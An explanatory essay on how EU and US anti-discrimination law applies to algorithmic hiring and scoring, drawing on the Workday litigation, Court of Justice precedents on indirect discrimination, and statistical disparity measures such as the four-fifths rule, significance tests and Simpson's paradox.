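# Human experts in discrimination decisions that algorithms can only partly assess

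## Two judgements about discrimination and where people make them

Employers, lenders and public agencies use software to score and rank people, and the laws against discrimination apply to what they do with the results. A program can do some of the checking by arithmetic, such as counting how many women and how many men a ranking puts near the bottom. Lawyers, regulators and judges decide whether any inequality is unlawful, which depends on who is compared with whom, how serious the harm is, and whether the organisation had a good enough reason for its rule. Recruiters, loan officers and caseworkers make a different judgement when they use the same software to decide about individuals.

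Suppose a company advertises an accounting job and receives 200 applications, 100 from women and 100 from men. Its software ranks the applications, giving credit for unbroken years in work. A recruiter rejects everyone in the lower half of the list, 65 women and 35 men. One of the rejected women has nine years' experience and a three-year gap when she was at home with a child.

The recruiter had to decide whether to reject her. That is a *case decision*, a decision about one person, such as refusing a job, a loan or a benefit. A *human reviewer* is anyone who, like the recruiter, makes, checks or reconsiders case decisions with the help of an algorithm's output. Whether the ranking discriminates unlawfully is a separate judgement, a *discrimination assessment*. It requires looking at all 200 applicants and at the company's reasons for rewarding unbroken employment, which a recruiter who opens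 one file at a time doesn't see. This assessment is the job of an *expert assessor*, a person with legal or equality expertise who may work inside the company, at a regulator or in a court.

The two answers can differ, because the ranking may be unlawful even if the woman was a weaker candidate than the people above her. A judge in California has already had to separate the two questions in a lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose platform employers use to collect and screen job applications. One of its tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer on a scale from "strong" to "low". In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify other applicants aged forty and over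 so that they could join his age claim. Workday objected that some of them had not been qualified for the jobs. Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question about the whole group, and that the injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Each person's qualifications could matter later, when the court considered damages.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely for both roles. When Workday told the court that its customers may use or ignore its AI features, the human in question was somebody at the employer who handles applications. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, use the opposite phrase, "human out of the loop", of fairness metrics, toolkits and checklists, which bear on the assessment of a system. A company can truthfully promise that a person looks at every rejection when nobody has ever examined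 the ranking. (Whether that person's look is enough for the law to treat the decision as a human one is another matter again.)

### Direct and indirect discrimination

A *protected characteristic* is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023), the list in EU employment law is racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, the list includes only ethnic origin and sex. Income is on neither list, so a credit model that disadvantages poor people falls outside the EU's equality directives unless it also disadvantages a protected group. Member states may go further than the directives require.

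*Direct discrimination* is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. The company would discriminate directly if its software deducted points for being a woman. *Indirect discrimination* happens when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. The credit for unbroken employment could be such a rule if career gaps explain why so many women ended up in the lower half. The EU's Court of Justice considered a simpler example in 2017, a rule that barred anyone shorter than 1.70 metres from applying to the police. The court treated the rule as indirect rather than direct discrimination because it did not mention sex but excluded far more women than men.

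The line between direct and indirect discrimination is less clear than the definitions suggest. The court treats some traits as equivalent to a protected characteristic because the two are so closely tied. In 1990 it held that refusing someone because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, but in 2017 it declined to treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues apply this case law to a recruitment tool that Amazon developed but says it never used. The tool marked applicants down for things like being on a women's chess team or attending an all-women's college. Weerts and colleagues think that if a European employer had used it, a court might have found either direct or indirect discrimination. The distinction matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination on fairly broad grounds, but direct discrimination only under a few exceptions written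 into the law.

The nearest American concepts to direct and indirect discrimination in EU law are *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*, which are often taught as translations. Disparate treatment is a poor translation of direct discrimination because it covers fewer cases: it requires intent, which EU law does not require for direct discrimination.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination based on race and age because he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Even if Workday knew of the effect, that would not have been enough to show intent. Lin allowed his disparate impact claims, which do not require intent, to go ahead.

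Software also makes it harder to say whose intent counts. At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyers to consider a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does so. If only employers could be liable, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers had no intent to discriminate. This was one of her reasons for accepting that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent when the employer has delegated the work of rejecting applicants to it. She did not extend this to every supplier. For example, a company that sells spreadsheet software is not liable when a customer uses it to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty.

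### The stages of a claim

If the rejected accountant sues in an EU country, she first has to establish a *prima facie case*, meaning enough evidence of discrimination that the accused party must answer it. According to Wachter and colleagues, she must show that a harm has occurred or is likely to, that it falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with its effect on others in a similar situation. For her, the harm is losing the chance of the job, the protected group is women, and the comparison group is the men who applied. Courts decide case by case how to define these groups and how large a gap between them is enough.

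She may not need figures for the whole pool. Weerts and colleagues point out that European courts rely more on context than American courts, which lean heavily on statistics. They describe a Dutch student who complained in 2022 that the face-recognition check in her university's online exams often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. She supported her complaint with her own experience and with published research showing that such software performs unequally across groups. In an interim judgement, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted this as a prima facie case of indirect racial discrimination.

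The burden of proof then shifts, as it did to the student's university. This interim judgement settles only who has to produce evidence next. In the accounting case, the company would now have to persuade the court. It could try to refute the claim, perhaps by showing that career gaps made no difference to the ranking, or it could concede the disadvantage and justify it. To justify it, the company needs a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. Hiring competent accountants is clearly a legitimate aim, but the company's means are harder to defend. If a short accounting test would find competent people just as well and exclude fewer women, the company has to use the test.

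An American disparate impact claim has a similar structure. The claimant must show a significant disparity, identify the specific practice she is challenging, and show that the practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job. How strong that defence must be is now politically contested. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later wrote it into statute. The EU's court introduced the concept of indirect discrimination only in 1986, in a case about a pension scheme that excluded part-time workers, most of them women.

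In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority. In June 2026 the Department of Justice published *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. The Department argued that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, pushed employers to commit racial discrimination themselves to avoid unequal results. On the Department's reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The claimant has to identify an alternative that is equally effective and produces less inequality. The accountant would therefore have to find the accounting test herself and prove that it works as well as the ranking.

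Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects the premise in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the law protects every group equally and forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer has nothing to fear if its screening is job-related and no less discriminatory method exists. This is a fair response to the charge that the doctrine punishes any difference in outcomes. But it does not fully answer the Department's worry about what a cautious employer does when it cannot be sure its justification will hold up.

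For now the change mainly affects federal enforcement. The opinion does not amend the statute or end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October 2026 a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's decades-old guidelines had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Mobley's private suit continues. Two weeks after the Department published its opinion, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge had again refused to dismiss claims against Workday.

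### Why people scored by software seldom notice

Every stage of a discrimination claim depends on someone suspecting discrimination. Wachter and colleagues argue that people used to form these suspicions in ordinary life. They saw which colleagues were promoted, compared supermarket prices, or could hear prejudice in how a manager spoke. On this account, a height rule is easy to challenge because applicants know the rule and anyone can look up how tall men and women are.

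The accountant has an email telling her that she was unsuccessful. She does not know that the software rewards unbroken employment, or even that there is any software. She cannot see the other 199 applications, and nobody will tell her that 65 of the 100 people the recruiter rejected were women. She is also unlikely to guess why she was ranked low, because machine learning finds patterns that people would not think of. The trait that lowered her ranking may have no obvious connection with being a woman. It may even single out a group that no law protects.

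Mobley's case shows how much it takes to get past this. He had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through employers that used Workday, and he alleged that all of them rejected him. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., when few recruiters are working. He could not say who got any of the jobs. The US District Court for the Northern District of California still let the disparate impact claims proceed, reasoning that his record was like that of a hundred similar applicants who had all failed with one employer.

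That reasoning is of little use to someone with one rejection, or with twenty from employers that use different software. Lin distinguished an earlier case against Uber, in which the court had refused to infer a disparity from a single dismissal. She was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations were plausible enough to go forward, not whether Workday's tools actually disadvantage older, Black or disabled applicants.

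The Court of Justice accepted in 1989 that a lack of transparency may help to shift the burden of proof onto the party that conceals information. Weerts and colleagues apply this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Over about a decade, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused parents of fraud, using a risk model that took account of whether they held Dutch citizenship. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. A court can draw conclusions from such redactions, but only once a parent's case reaches court, and it took years of investigation to establish the scale of the affair.

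Even a claimant who gets that far may struggle to identify what she is challenging. Wachter and colleagues mention a Hungarian public housing case in which the system was complex, but the decision-makers could test its policies one at a time. They doubt that anyone can do this with a modern machine-learning model, whose parts do not correspond to separate rules. Lin's ruling partly avoids this problem. She accepted the use of the screening tools as the "specific employment practice" that American law requires, so Mobley did not have to point to a rule inside them. The difficulty returns when the employer tries to justify the practice. A company may well cite its model's accuracy, and an outsider who knows nothing about the training data can hardly dispute it.

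The missing information exists, but Workday's contracts forbid the company to look at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period Mobley's age claim covers, which began in September 2020. It acknowledged to the US District Court for the Northern District of California that it can tell which customers have switched on AI features and, if the customer consents, what score its skills-matching tool gave an applicant. Lin thought it likely that applicants' ages could often be estimated from their graduation years.

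## What a court must decide before it finds discrimination

Suppose the court that hears the accountant's claim has all 200 applications, the ranking, and the software that produced it, none of which she has. It can count the rejected women in seconds, but the judges must still decide which applicants belong in the count, whom to compare with whom, and how large a gap matters. European courts settle these questions case by case, a practice that Wachter and colleagues call *contextual equality*. They argue that nobody can automate European discrimination law while this practice lasts, because the courts don't provide the general answers that a programmer needs in advance.

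They studied rulings by the EU's Court of Justice and national courts and identified five questions that judges answer afresh in each case: how far the contested rule reaches, which group it disadvantages, which group is the right comparison, whether the harm amounts to a "particular disadvantage", and which evidence counts. All five belong to the prima facie case. The EU directives give little guidance on these questions because the directives only set a minimum that each member state writes into its own law.

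### Who belongs in the comparison

A court compares the people to whom the contested rule applies. In *Allonby* (2004) the Court of Justice tied the comparison to the "single source" that is responsible for the inequality and could correct it, such as an employer, a legislature or a trade union. The statistics must cover the same group of people. In *Voß* (2007) the Court did not accept figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the contested rule applied to the whole of Germany. It accepted Bavarian figures in *Gerster* (1997), where the rule covered only Bavaria's civil servants.

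It is harder to determine whom an online system reaches. Wachter and colleagues ask who would be in the comparison if Amazon advertised a job: everyone in the world who might have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the applicants who met the minimum requirements. This choice could decide the accountant's case. Suppose 42 of the women and 78 of the men hold an accounting certificate, and everyone without one landed in the lower half of the ranking. Among the certificate holders, the recruiter rejected 7 women and 13 men, which is one in six of each. Both sides' arithmetic would be correct, but the company would argue that only certificate holders ever had a chance of getting the job, so there is no gap to explain. The accountant would reply that the company never told applicants they needed a certificate.

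The claimant must also connect the disadvantage to a protected group. She can define the group broadly, as women, or more narrowly, and in 2010 the Court accepted a claim about a subcategory of men. But it has refused to combine protected characteristics. David Parris's pension scheme would pay a pension to his surviving civil partner only if they had formed the partnership before he turned 60. They had been together for 30 years, but the law did not allow civil partnerships until after his 60th birthday. The rule therefore disadvantaged gay people of his generation. The Court held in *Parris* (2016) that a rule cannot discriminate through the combination of age and sexual orientation if it does not discriminate through either one alone.

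A software ranking might be acceptable for women as a whole and for people over forty as a whole, yet still put women over forty near the bottom. An auditor could easily find that pattern, but on the reasoning in *Parris*, those women would have no claim under EU law unless they could show discrimination based on sex alone or age alone.

Judges must also decide whom to compare the claimant's group with, because equal treatment means treating people in similar situations alike. They have had to consider whether part-time workers are comparable to full-time workers, and whether clinical therapists do work equal to that of pharmacists. Sometimes they must decide whether the claimant needs a definite comparison group at all. In *Maniero* (2018), a German foundation reserved a scholarship for people who had passed the country's first state law examination. A man with a law degree from outside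 the EU claimed that this disadvantaged people by ethnic origin. The Court wanted "a specific concrete comparison" and saw nothing to show that the rule affected one ethnic group more than another. It had taken the same approach in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the case about country of birth, which concerned extra identity checks on some people taking out car loans.

In a dispute about a job that required knowledge of Swedish, the Swedish Labour Court accepted that the requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, without asking which ethnic group they belonged to. A mixed group of foreigners could therefore make out a prima facie case in Sweden on grounds that had failed in Luxembourg. However, the Labour Court went on to find the requirement justified.

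### How large the gap must be

A court decides whether a harm is a particular disadvantage by looking at what the harm is, how badly it affects each person, and how many members of the protected group it affects compared with others. Wachter and colleagues read the law as giving more weight to the numbers than to severity, so a small harm to many people can be enough. The Court of Justice usually describes the gap it requires in words, such as "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. When it has relied on percentages, it has inferred discrimination where women were 80%, 87%, 87.9% and 89% of the people affected. In *Nolte* (1995), an Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, thought that 60% would probably be "quite insufficient". Women were 65% of the applicants our recruiter rejected, which is between that figure and the percentages from which the Court has inferred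 discrimination.

*Seymour-Smith* (1999) is the best-known case about the size of a gap. British law allowed employees to claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In the workforce, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought the difference of 8.5 percentage points too small to indicate discrimination. The gap looks larger in the share of each group shut out. The condition excluded 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, so a woman was 38% more likely than a man to be without protection. If equal numbers of men and women had been in work, women would have made up 58% of the people excluded, which is close to the figure dismissed in *Nolte*.

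These precedents support different conclusions in the accountant's case. The upper half of the ranking included 65% of the men and 35% of the women, a difference of 30 points and more than three times the gap in *Seymour-Smith*. But if the court considers the share of women among the rejected, the figure is 65%, which is much closer to the 60% in *Nolte* than to the 80% that has been enough.

Even if courts settled on a percentage, it would not apply in every case. The Court accepted in *Seymour-Smith* that a smaller gap can be evidence of discrimination if it has persisted for a long time. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, has applied a lower threshold for small minorities. In *D.H. and Others v the Czech Republic* (2007), Roma children made up between 50% and 90% of the classes in special schools, while Roma were about 2% of the population.

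In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court also said that the "best approach" is to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot satisfy the rule with the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the "gold standard" and complain that courts often ignore it and look at only one side. An example is *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), usually called *Bilka*, which concerned a pension scheme that excluded part-time workers. The company pointed out that 81.3% of its pensions went to women, who were only 72% of its staff, so the scheme appeared to favour women. The Court of Justice focused on the part-timers outside the scheme. It held that excluding them is unlawful if this affects far more women than men and the company cannot justify it.

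A court that looks only at rejected applicants can miss discrimination. Suppose, in a variation on an example from Wachter and colleagues, that a firm rejects 25 white men, 25 white women, 25 black men and 25 black women, and hires ten people, all of them white men. The rejected group is evenly balanced by race and sex, so the preference for white men shows up only among the ten people hired.

The Court of Justice dealt with a problem similar to the one in *Bilka* in July 2024, after Wachter and colleagues had written. A German dialysis provider, KfH, paid part-time staff an overtime supplement only when they worked more than full-time hours. Women made up most of both its part-time and full-time staff. The Court held that the rule could still discriminate indirectly against women, without proof that the full-timers were mainly men. The ruling makes it harder for an employer to defend a rule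 by pointing to the many women who benefit from it, but it does not set the size of gap a programmer should look for.

### Cases without statistics

A claimant may not need statistics. In *Meister* (2012), the Court confirmed that she can prove indirect discrimination "by any means". Wachter and colleagues list statistics, common sense, inferences from circumstances, and situation testing, in which someone applies to an organisation to see how it treats them. Courts disagree about whether to admit situation testing. In *Schnorbus* (2000), applicants for certain posts in Germany got preference if they had done military service. Only men had to serve, so the Court did not ask for statistics on applicants by sex.

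*Feryn* (2008) and *Accept* (2013) went further, though both concerned direct discrimination. In *Feryn*, a Belgian firm said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. In *Accept*, a man speaking for a Romanian football club said that he would not hire a gay player. The Court did not require a rejected applicant in *Feryn*, because such a statement is likely to deter people from applying. The burden of proof passed to the employer. In both cases the Court suggested how an employer might answer, for example by showing that it routinely recruits the people it is accused of excluding.

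Courts have good reasons not to insist on statistics. The Advocate General in *Nolte* feared a "battle of numbers", which favours whoever can afford the better statistician. The numbers often do not exist, because European data protection law discourages organisations from recording people's ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation. When they do exist, the claimant may not be able to get them, since the Court has held that an employer does not have to release other people's personal data to help her. A court may also be unconvinced by figures that look persuasive. For example, in 2010 Germany's Federal Labour Court overruled a Berlin court in a dispute about the shortage of women in management.

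The alternatives to statistics are much weaker when software is involved. A company that uses a biased ranking does not announce whom it will not hire, and common sense is not much help with a pattern that nobody would have guessed. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect statistics to become the normal evidence in these cases. That would make the choices about reach and comparison groups matter more, since every statistic depends on them.

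### Justifying the rule

An employer that loses on all five questions can still win by justifying its rule. It must show that the rule has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. This test goes back to *Bilka*, under which a court asks whether the rule meets a real need of the business. Lawyers often add a final requirement that the rule be proportionate, because even a necessary rule may do more harm than its aim justifies.

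Most employers can name a legitimate aim, though Wachter and colleagues doubt that purely economic reasons or customer satisfaction are enough on their own. According to the Advocate General's opinion in *Bilka*, reproduced on lagen.nu, the company said it wanted to encourage full-time work because shop workers had been scarce and few people wanted to work late afternoons or Saturdays. A judge could accept all of this and still doubt that withholding a pension from part-timers leads more people to work on Saturdays, or ask why the company did not pay more for Saturday shifts. The Court of Justice left those judgements to the German courts.

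The main question in a dispute about Lufthansa's pilots was whether the airline needed to require a height between 1.65 and 1.98 metres. A woman who was 1.615 metres tall applied for pilot training, gave her height as 1.65 metres and passed the aptitude tests, but was rejected at the medical examination. According to the *Terminvorschau*, a preview of hearings at Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), she argued that far more women than men are shorter than 1.65 metres and that other airlines accept shorter pilots. Lufthansa replied that aviation law requires "sufficient" height without giving a figure. The airline and the union had set the figure in a collective agreement, and Lufthansa argued that the law leaves such assessments to them.

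Safety was a legitimate aim, and Lufthansa's minimum height of 1.65 metres for pilots was at least plausibly suitable for achieving it. In DW's *Flight safety or discrimination?* (2016), a Lufthansa spokesman explained that a pilot must be able to reach every control in every aircraft in the fleet, and a pilot almost 1.90 metres tall said that even he sometimes had to stretch. But it was hard to believe that 1.65 metres was necessary. The Local's *Is minimum height for pilots unfair to women?* (2016) reported that Lufthansa's subsidiary Swiss accepted pilots of 1.60 metres and the German air force accepted pilots of 1.55 metres. Air Berlin had no minimum because its cockpit seats were adjustable.

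The state labour court in Cologne found indirect discrimination in 2014. According to stol.it's *Gericht Lufthansa diskriminiert Frauen bei Pilotenausbildung*, presiding judge Jochen Sievers noted that the rule excluded almost 40% of women and wondered whether a cushion might help. But the woman received no money, because the court thought she had suffered no material loss. She appealed, and the parties settled in 2016 without a ruling from the Federal Labour Court.

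Another German court later upheld a minimum height only two centimetres lower. Schreiner and Stephan (2019), in *Uniform minimum body height standards in the police service*, report that the Higher Administrative Court in Münster allowed the police to require all recruits to be at least 1.63 metres tall. Flying an aircraft and policing a street make different physical demands, and the courts had different evidence about what the job required, so the two rulings do not show that the legal limit for a height rule lies between 1.63 and 1.65 metres.

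An engineer could help a court with part of this. In the accounting case, she could remove the credit for unbroken employment, run the ranking again, and measure how much worse it became at finding good accountants. If it became no worse, the company could hardly call the credit necessary. Suppose, though, that the new ranking rejects as many men as women but finds three fewer good accountants in every hundred. More testing could measure that loss more precisely, but someone would still have to decide whether the company must accept it for the sake of equal treatment.

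### Two claims about automation

Wachter and colleagues make two separate claims. The first is that the law contains no fixed rule for a programmer to encode. The second is that only courts and regulators "possess the democratic legitimacy necessary" to settle the open questions. If only the first claim is right, a company could fill the gaps in the law with its own thresholds and nobody could object. If the second is right, a program would have no authority to decide cases, even if the law did contain a fixed rule and the program applied it perfectly.

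The cases support the claim about content well, at least for disputes that reach the highest courts. But other judges and lawyers found those disputes difficult, so the case law does not prove that every discrimination assessment is open to argument. For example, a company does not need a ruling from the Court of Justice to know that software should not deduct points for being a woman. The absence of fixed rules also does not rule out a program that could weigh facts against a loose standard, as a judge does.

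The claim about authority is less well defended. Wachter and colleagues reasonably worry that developers' preferences will replace the judgement of courts, one system at a time, but they say little about why courts and regulators in particular have the necessary legitimacy. Taken literally, the claim would also forbid the company in our example to reach any conclusion about the law, even though it has to decide whether its ranking is lawful before using it, and most rankings will never come before a judge. The claim makes more sense if it means that a company may form its own view of the law but a court must be able to overrule it. Wachter and colleagues seem to accept this, since they want companies to look for possible discrimination in advance and propose statistics as an "early warning system".

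### Fixing the answers in advance

If the problem is that the law has no thresholds, legislators could set some. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this and say their conclusion holds only until the law changes. The claim about authority does not prevent legislators from doing so, since they have a stronger democratic mandate than judges. American agencies have had a rule of thumb for disparities in hiring, the four-fifths rule, since 1978.

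It is difficult to find a threshold that works. A threshold of 80%, taken from the cases about women, would have cleared a Czech special school where half the children were Roma, even though that is 25 times their share of the population. A better formula could adjust for the size of the minority, but courts could no longer take a small gap seriously when it has lasted for decades, as they do now. Legislators would also have answered only one of the five questions. The company and the accountant could agree on the threshold and still disagree about whether to count people without a certificate. Fixed thresholds would probably make the law more predictable and automate part of the assessment, without making judges unnecessary.

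A more troubling objection is that vagueness helps the companies the law is supposed to restrain. If no test is official, a developer can try several and publish the one its system passes. Wachter and colleagues raise this problem, warning of "runaway subjectivity" that would favour "would-be discriminators". They also expect that only the companies that run these systems will have the data and skill to produce the evidence, unless regulators step in.

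They reply that every company should report the same comparison, covering both the people who lost and the people who benefited, and that a court should decide what the result means. This would make it harder for a company to choose a favourable formula. But the accountant's employer could apply the required formula correctly and still report no gap by counting only the certificate holders. To prevent that, a regulator would also have to specify whom to count in each kind of case, or at least make the company report the result for all applicants and explain why it left anyone out.

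### Whether biased algorithms discriminate directly

All of this assumes that biased software discriminates indirectly. Wachter and colleagues expect direct discrimination to be rare in automated systems, because data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data and software easily finds substitutes for it. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), however, argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that much algorithmic bias is direct discrimination. If they are right, much of the argument about contextual equality matters less. A claimant would not need to show a particular disadvantage to a whole group, and an employer could rarely justify what it had done, so the three percentage points of lost accuracy would be irrelevant.

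European law gives this view some support. As the pregnancy ruling shows, a company that removes sex from its data may still face a claim of direct discrimination if its software relies on something closely enough tied to sex. The substitutes that Wachter and colleagues expect software to find could be grounds for such a claim, which weakens their reason for thinking these claims will be rare.

Their case for leaving the judgement to people is stronger than their prediction. Someone has to decide which substitutes are close enough to a protected characteristic, and the Court has accepted pregnancy as a stand-in for sex but not country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin. Software that deducted points for maternity leave would be an obvious candidate for direct discrimination. Software that gave credit for unbroken employment probably would not, since men have career gaps too and many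 women have none. But a machine-learning model might penalise only gaps of about a year that begin around the age of thirty. Most of the people it marked down would be mothers, but a few would be men who had been ill or had gone travelling. The rulings on pregnancy and country of birth do not settle whether that would be direct or indirect discrimination.

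## What statistical measures of disparity calculate and what they leave out

If the accountant claims indirect discrimination, her first evidence will probably be a count of who was rejected and who went forward. Software can calculate many measures from that count, and two of them can give conflicting results for the same 200 applications. All of them depend on choices that the formulas don't settle, such as whose applications to include.

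### Shares of the winners and the losers

Wachter and colleagues build their measures from two fractions. D is the protected group's share of the people a decision disadvantages, and A is its share of the people who benefit. The recruiter rejected 65 women and 35 men and kept 35 women and 65 men, so for women D is 65% and A is 35%. *Demographic disparity* exists when D > A, which happens whenever the protected group succeeds less often than everyone else, however small the difference. To avoid it, a graduate school that admits 35% of its white applicants must also admit 35% of its black applicants.

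European courts have often used a stricter test without naming it, which Wachter and colleagues call *negative dominance*. Under this test, the protected group must make up more than half of the losers and less than half of the winners, or D > 50% > A. In practice, courts have usually required the group to make up much more than a bare majority of the losers. The early cases were about women, who were roughly half of the people affected. When a group is exactly half, the two tests always agree, because D can't be above 50% unless A is below it.

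The tests for demographic disparity and negative dominance can give different results when the disadvantaged group is a minority. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 55 women and 55 men that makes a decision disadvantaging all the women. To pass either test, it would have to disadvantage all 55 men too. A second company has 100 white employees and 10 black employees, and disadvantages all 10 black employees. To remove the demographic disparity, it would have to disadvantage all 100 white employees too. To avoid negative dominance, it would have to disadvantage only ten of them. Black employees would then make up 10 of the 20 people disadvantaged, which is not more than 50%, although every black employee would be disadvantaged and 90 of the 100 white employees would not.

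In a similar real dispute in Britain, courts treated a refusal to hire men with beards as religious discrimination against Sikhs. Wachter and colleagues put the share of British men with facial hair at 37% and the share who are practising Sikhs at 0.8%. If all of those Sikhs have beards, they make up about 2.2% of the men the rule excludes. (The article prints 1.9%, but 0.8 divided by 37 is 2.2%.) A is zero because none of them can get the job. The rule excludes the whole religious group, yet D is far below 50%.

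Negative dominance also lets companies use a trick that Wachter and colleagues call "divide and conquer". The accountant's employer could split the 65 rejected women by ethnicity. If no group had more than 50 women, none would be a majority of the 100 people rejected, and the company could say it had passed the test for each group.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that courts should prefer demographic disparity, and their argument is convincing as it applies to minorities. But since any gap can trigger this test, it will be triggered nearly all the time. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, makes this complaint about American law, arguing that almost every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group, so employers end up examining nearly everything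 they do by race. Whether or not the Department's constitutional conclusions are right, D > A is of little use without some measure of how large the gap is.

### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

American agencies measure the gap by comparing selection rates, the proportion of each group that succeeds. Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a group's rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The group's rate divided by the highest rate is the *impact ratio*. In the accountant's case it is 35% divided by 65%, or 0.54, well below the threshold of 0.8. The British rule in *Seymour-Smith* would have passed, since 68.9% divided by 77.4% is 0.89.

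One advantage of the impact ratio over comparing D with A is that it doesn't depend on the size of the group. Suppose a firm accepts 50 of 100 white applicants and 2 of 10 black applicants. D, the black share of rejected applicants, is 14%, and A, the black share of accepted applicants, is 4%. If the firm had instead accepted 20 of 100 black applicants, their acceptance rate would still be 20%, but D would be 62% and A 29%, so the gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 33. The impact ratio, 20% divided by 50%, is 0.4 in both cases.

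However, as in *Seymour-Smith*, a gap can look much larger when failures are counted instead of successes. A benefits agency that approves 95% of claims from one group and 80% from another has an impact ratio of 0.84, which is above the threshold, but people in the second group are four times as likely to be refused. Refusals are arguably what matters when most applicants expect approval.

Small numbers cause a different problem. A firm that accepts six of ten men and four of ten women has an impact ratio of 0.67, but one different decision in each group would have made the rates equal. A significance test estimates how easily chance alone could produce a gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard one for comparing two selection rates:

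z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If z is at least 1.96, a gap that large would appear at most about one time in twenty if both groups really had the same chance. For the accountant's employer, z is 4.2. For the firm with twenty applicants, it is 0.9, so the test can't distinguish the gap from luck.

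With enough people, the test has the opposite fault and flags gaps too small to matter. If a platform accepts 50.5% of 500,000 men and 50% of 500,000 women, z is 5, far past the threshold, although the impact ratio is 0.99 and women's chances are barely lower than men's. Under the federal guidelines, a gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule counts only if it is significant in both practical and statistical terms. Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to medicine, where a drug can have a statistically significant effect that is too small to help any patient. They would rather give judges plain percentages than test results, partly to avoid another "battle of numbers" between statisticians.

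The four-fifths rule may not last in its present form. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its version of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Other agencies could keep applying theirs, but employers would have less official guidance on how to measure an impact and defend it.

### Comparing people who share an attribute

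*Conditional demographic disparity* compares only people who share some attribute R, such as the job they applied for, whereas the measures so far compare everyone together. D_R is the protected group's share of the losers who have that attribute, A_R is its share of the winners who have it, and there is a disparity if D_R > A_R. For example, to avoid a disparity, a graduate school that admits 70% of white applicants with perfect grades must also admit 70% of black applicants with perfect grades.

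Suppose a university has two departments, each with 120 applicants.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of those rejected (D) | Women's share of those accepted (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department X | 60 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 17% | 17% |
| Department Y | 4 of 20 | 20 of 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Whole university | 64 of 120 | 32 of 120 | 61% | 33% |

Overall, 53% of the men and 27% of the women are accepted, an impact ratio of 0.5. But department X accepts 60% of each sex, and department Y accepts 20%. The overall disparity arises because most of the women applied to department Y and most of the men to department X.

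Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and the usual real example is a 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university had admitted 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants. Wachter and colleagues use published figures for six departments, in which women were 46% of the people rejected and 32% of those admitted. This is a demographic disparity, although negative dominance does not detect it because women were less than half of those rejected. About half of the men, but only 7% of the women, had applied to the two departments that admitted more than 60% of their applicants. When Wachter and colleagues average the departments, weighted by number of applicants, women are 42% of the people admitted and 40% of those rejected, so the conditional figures slightly favour women.

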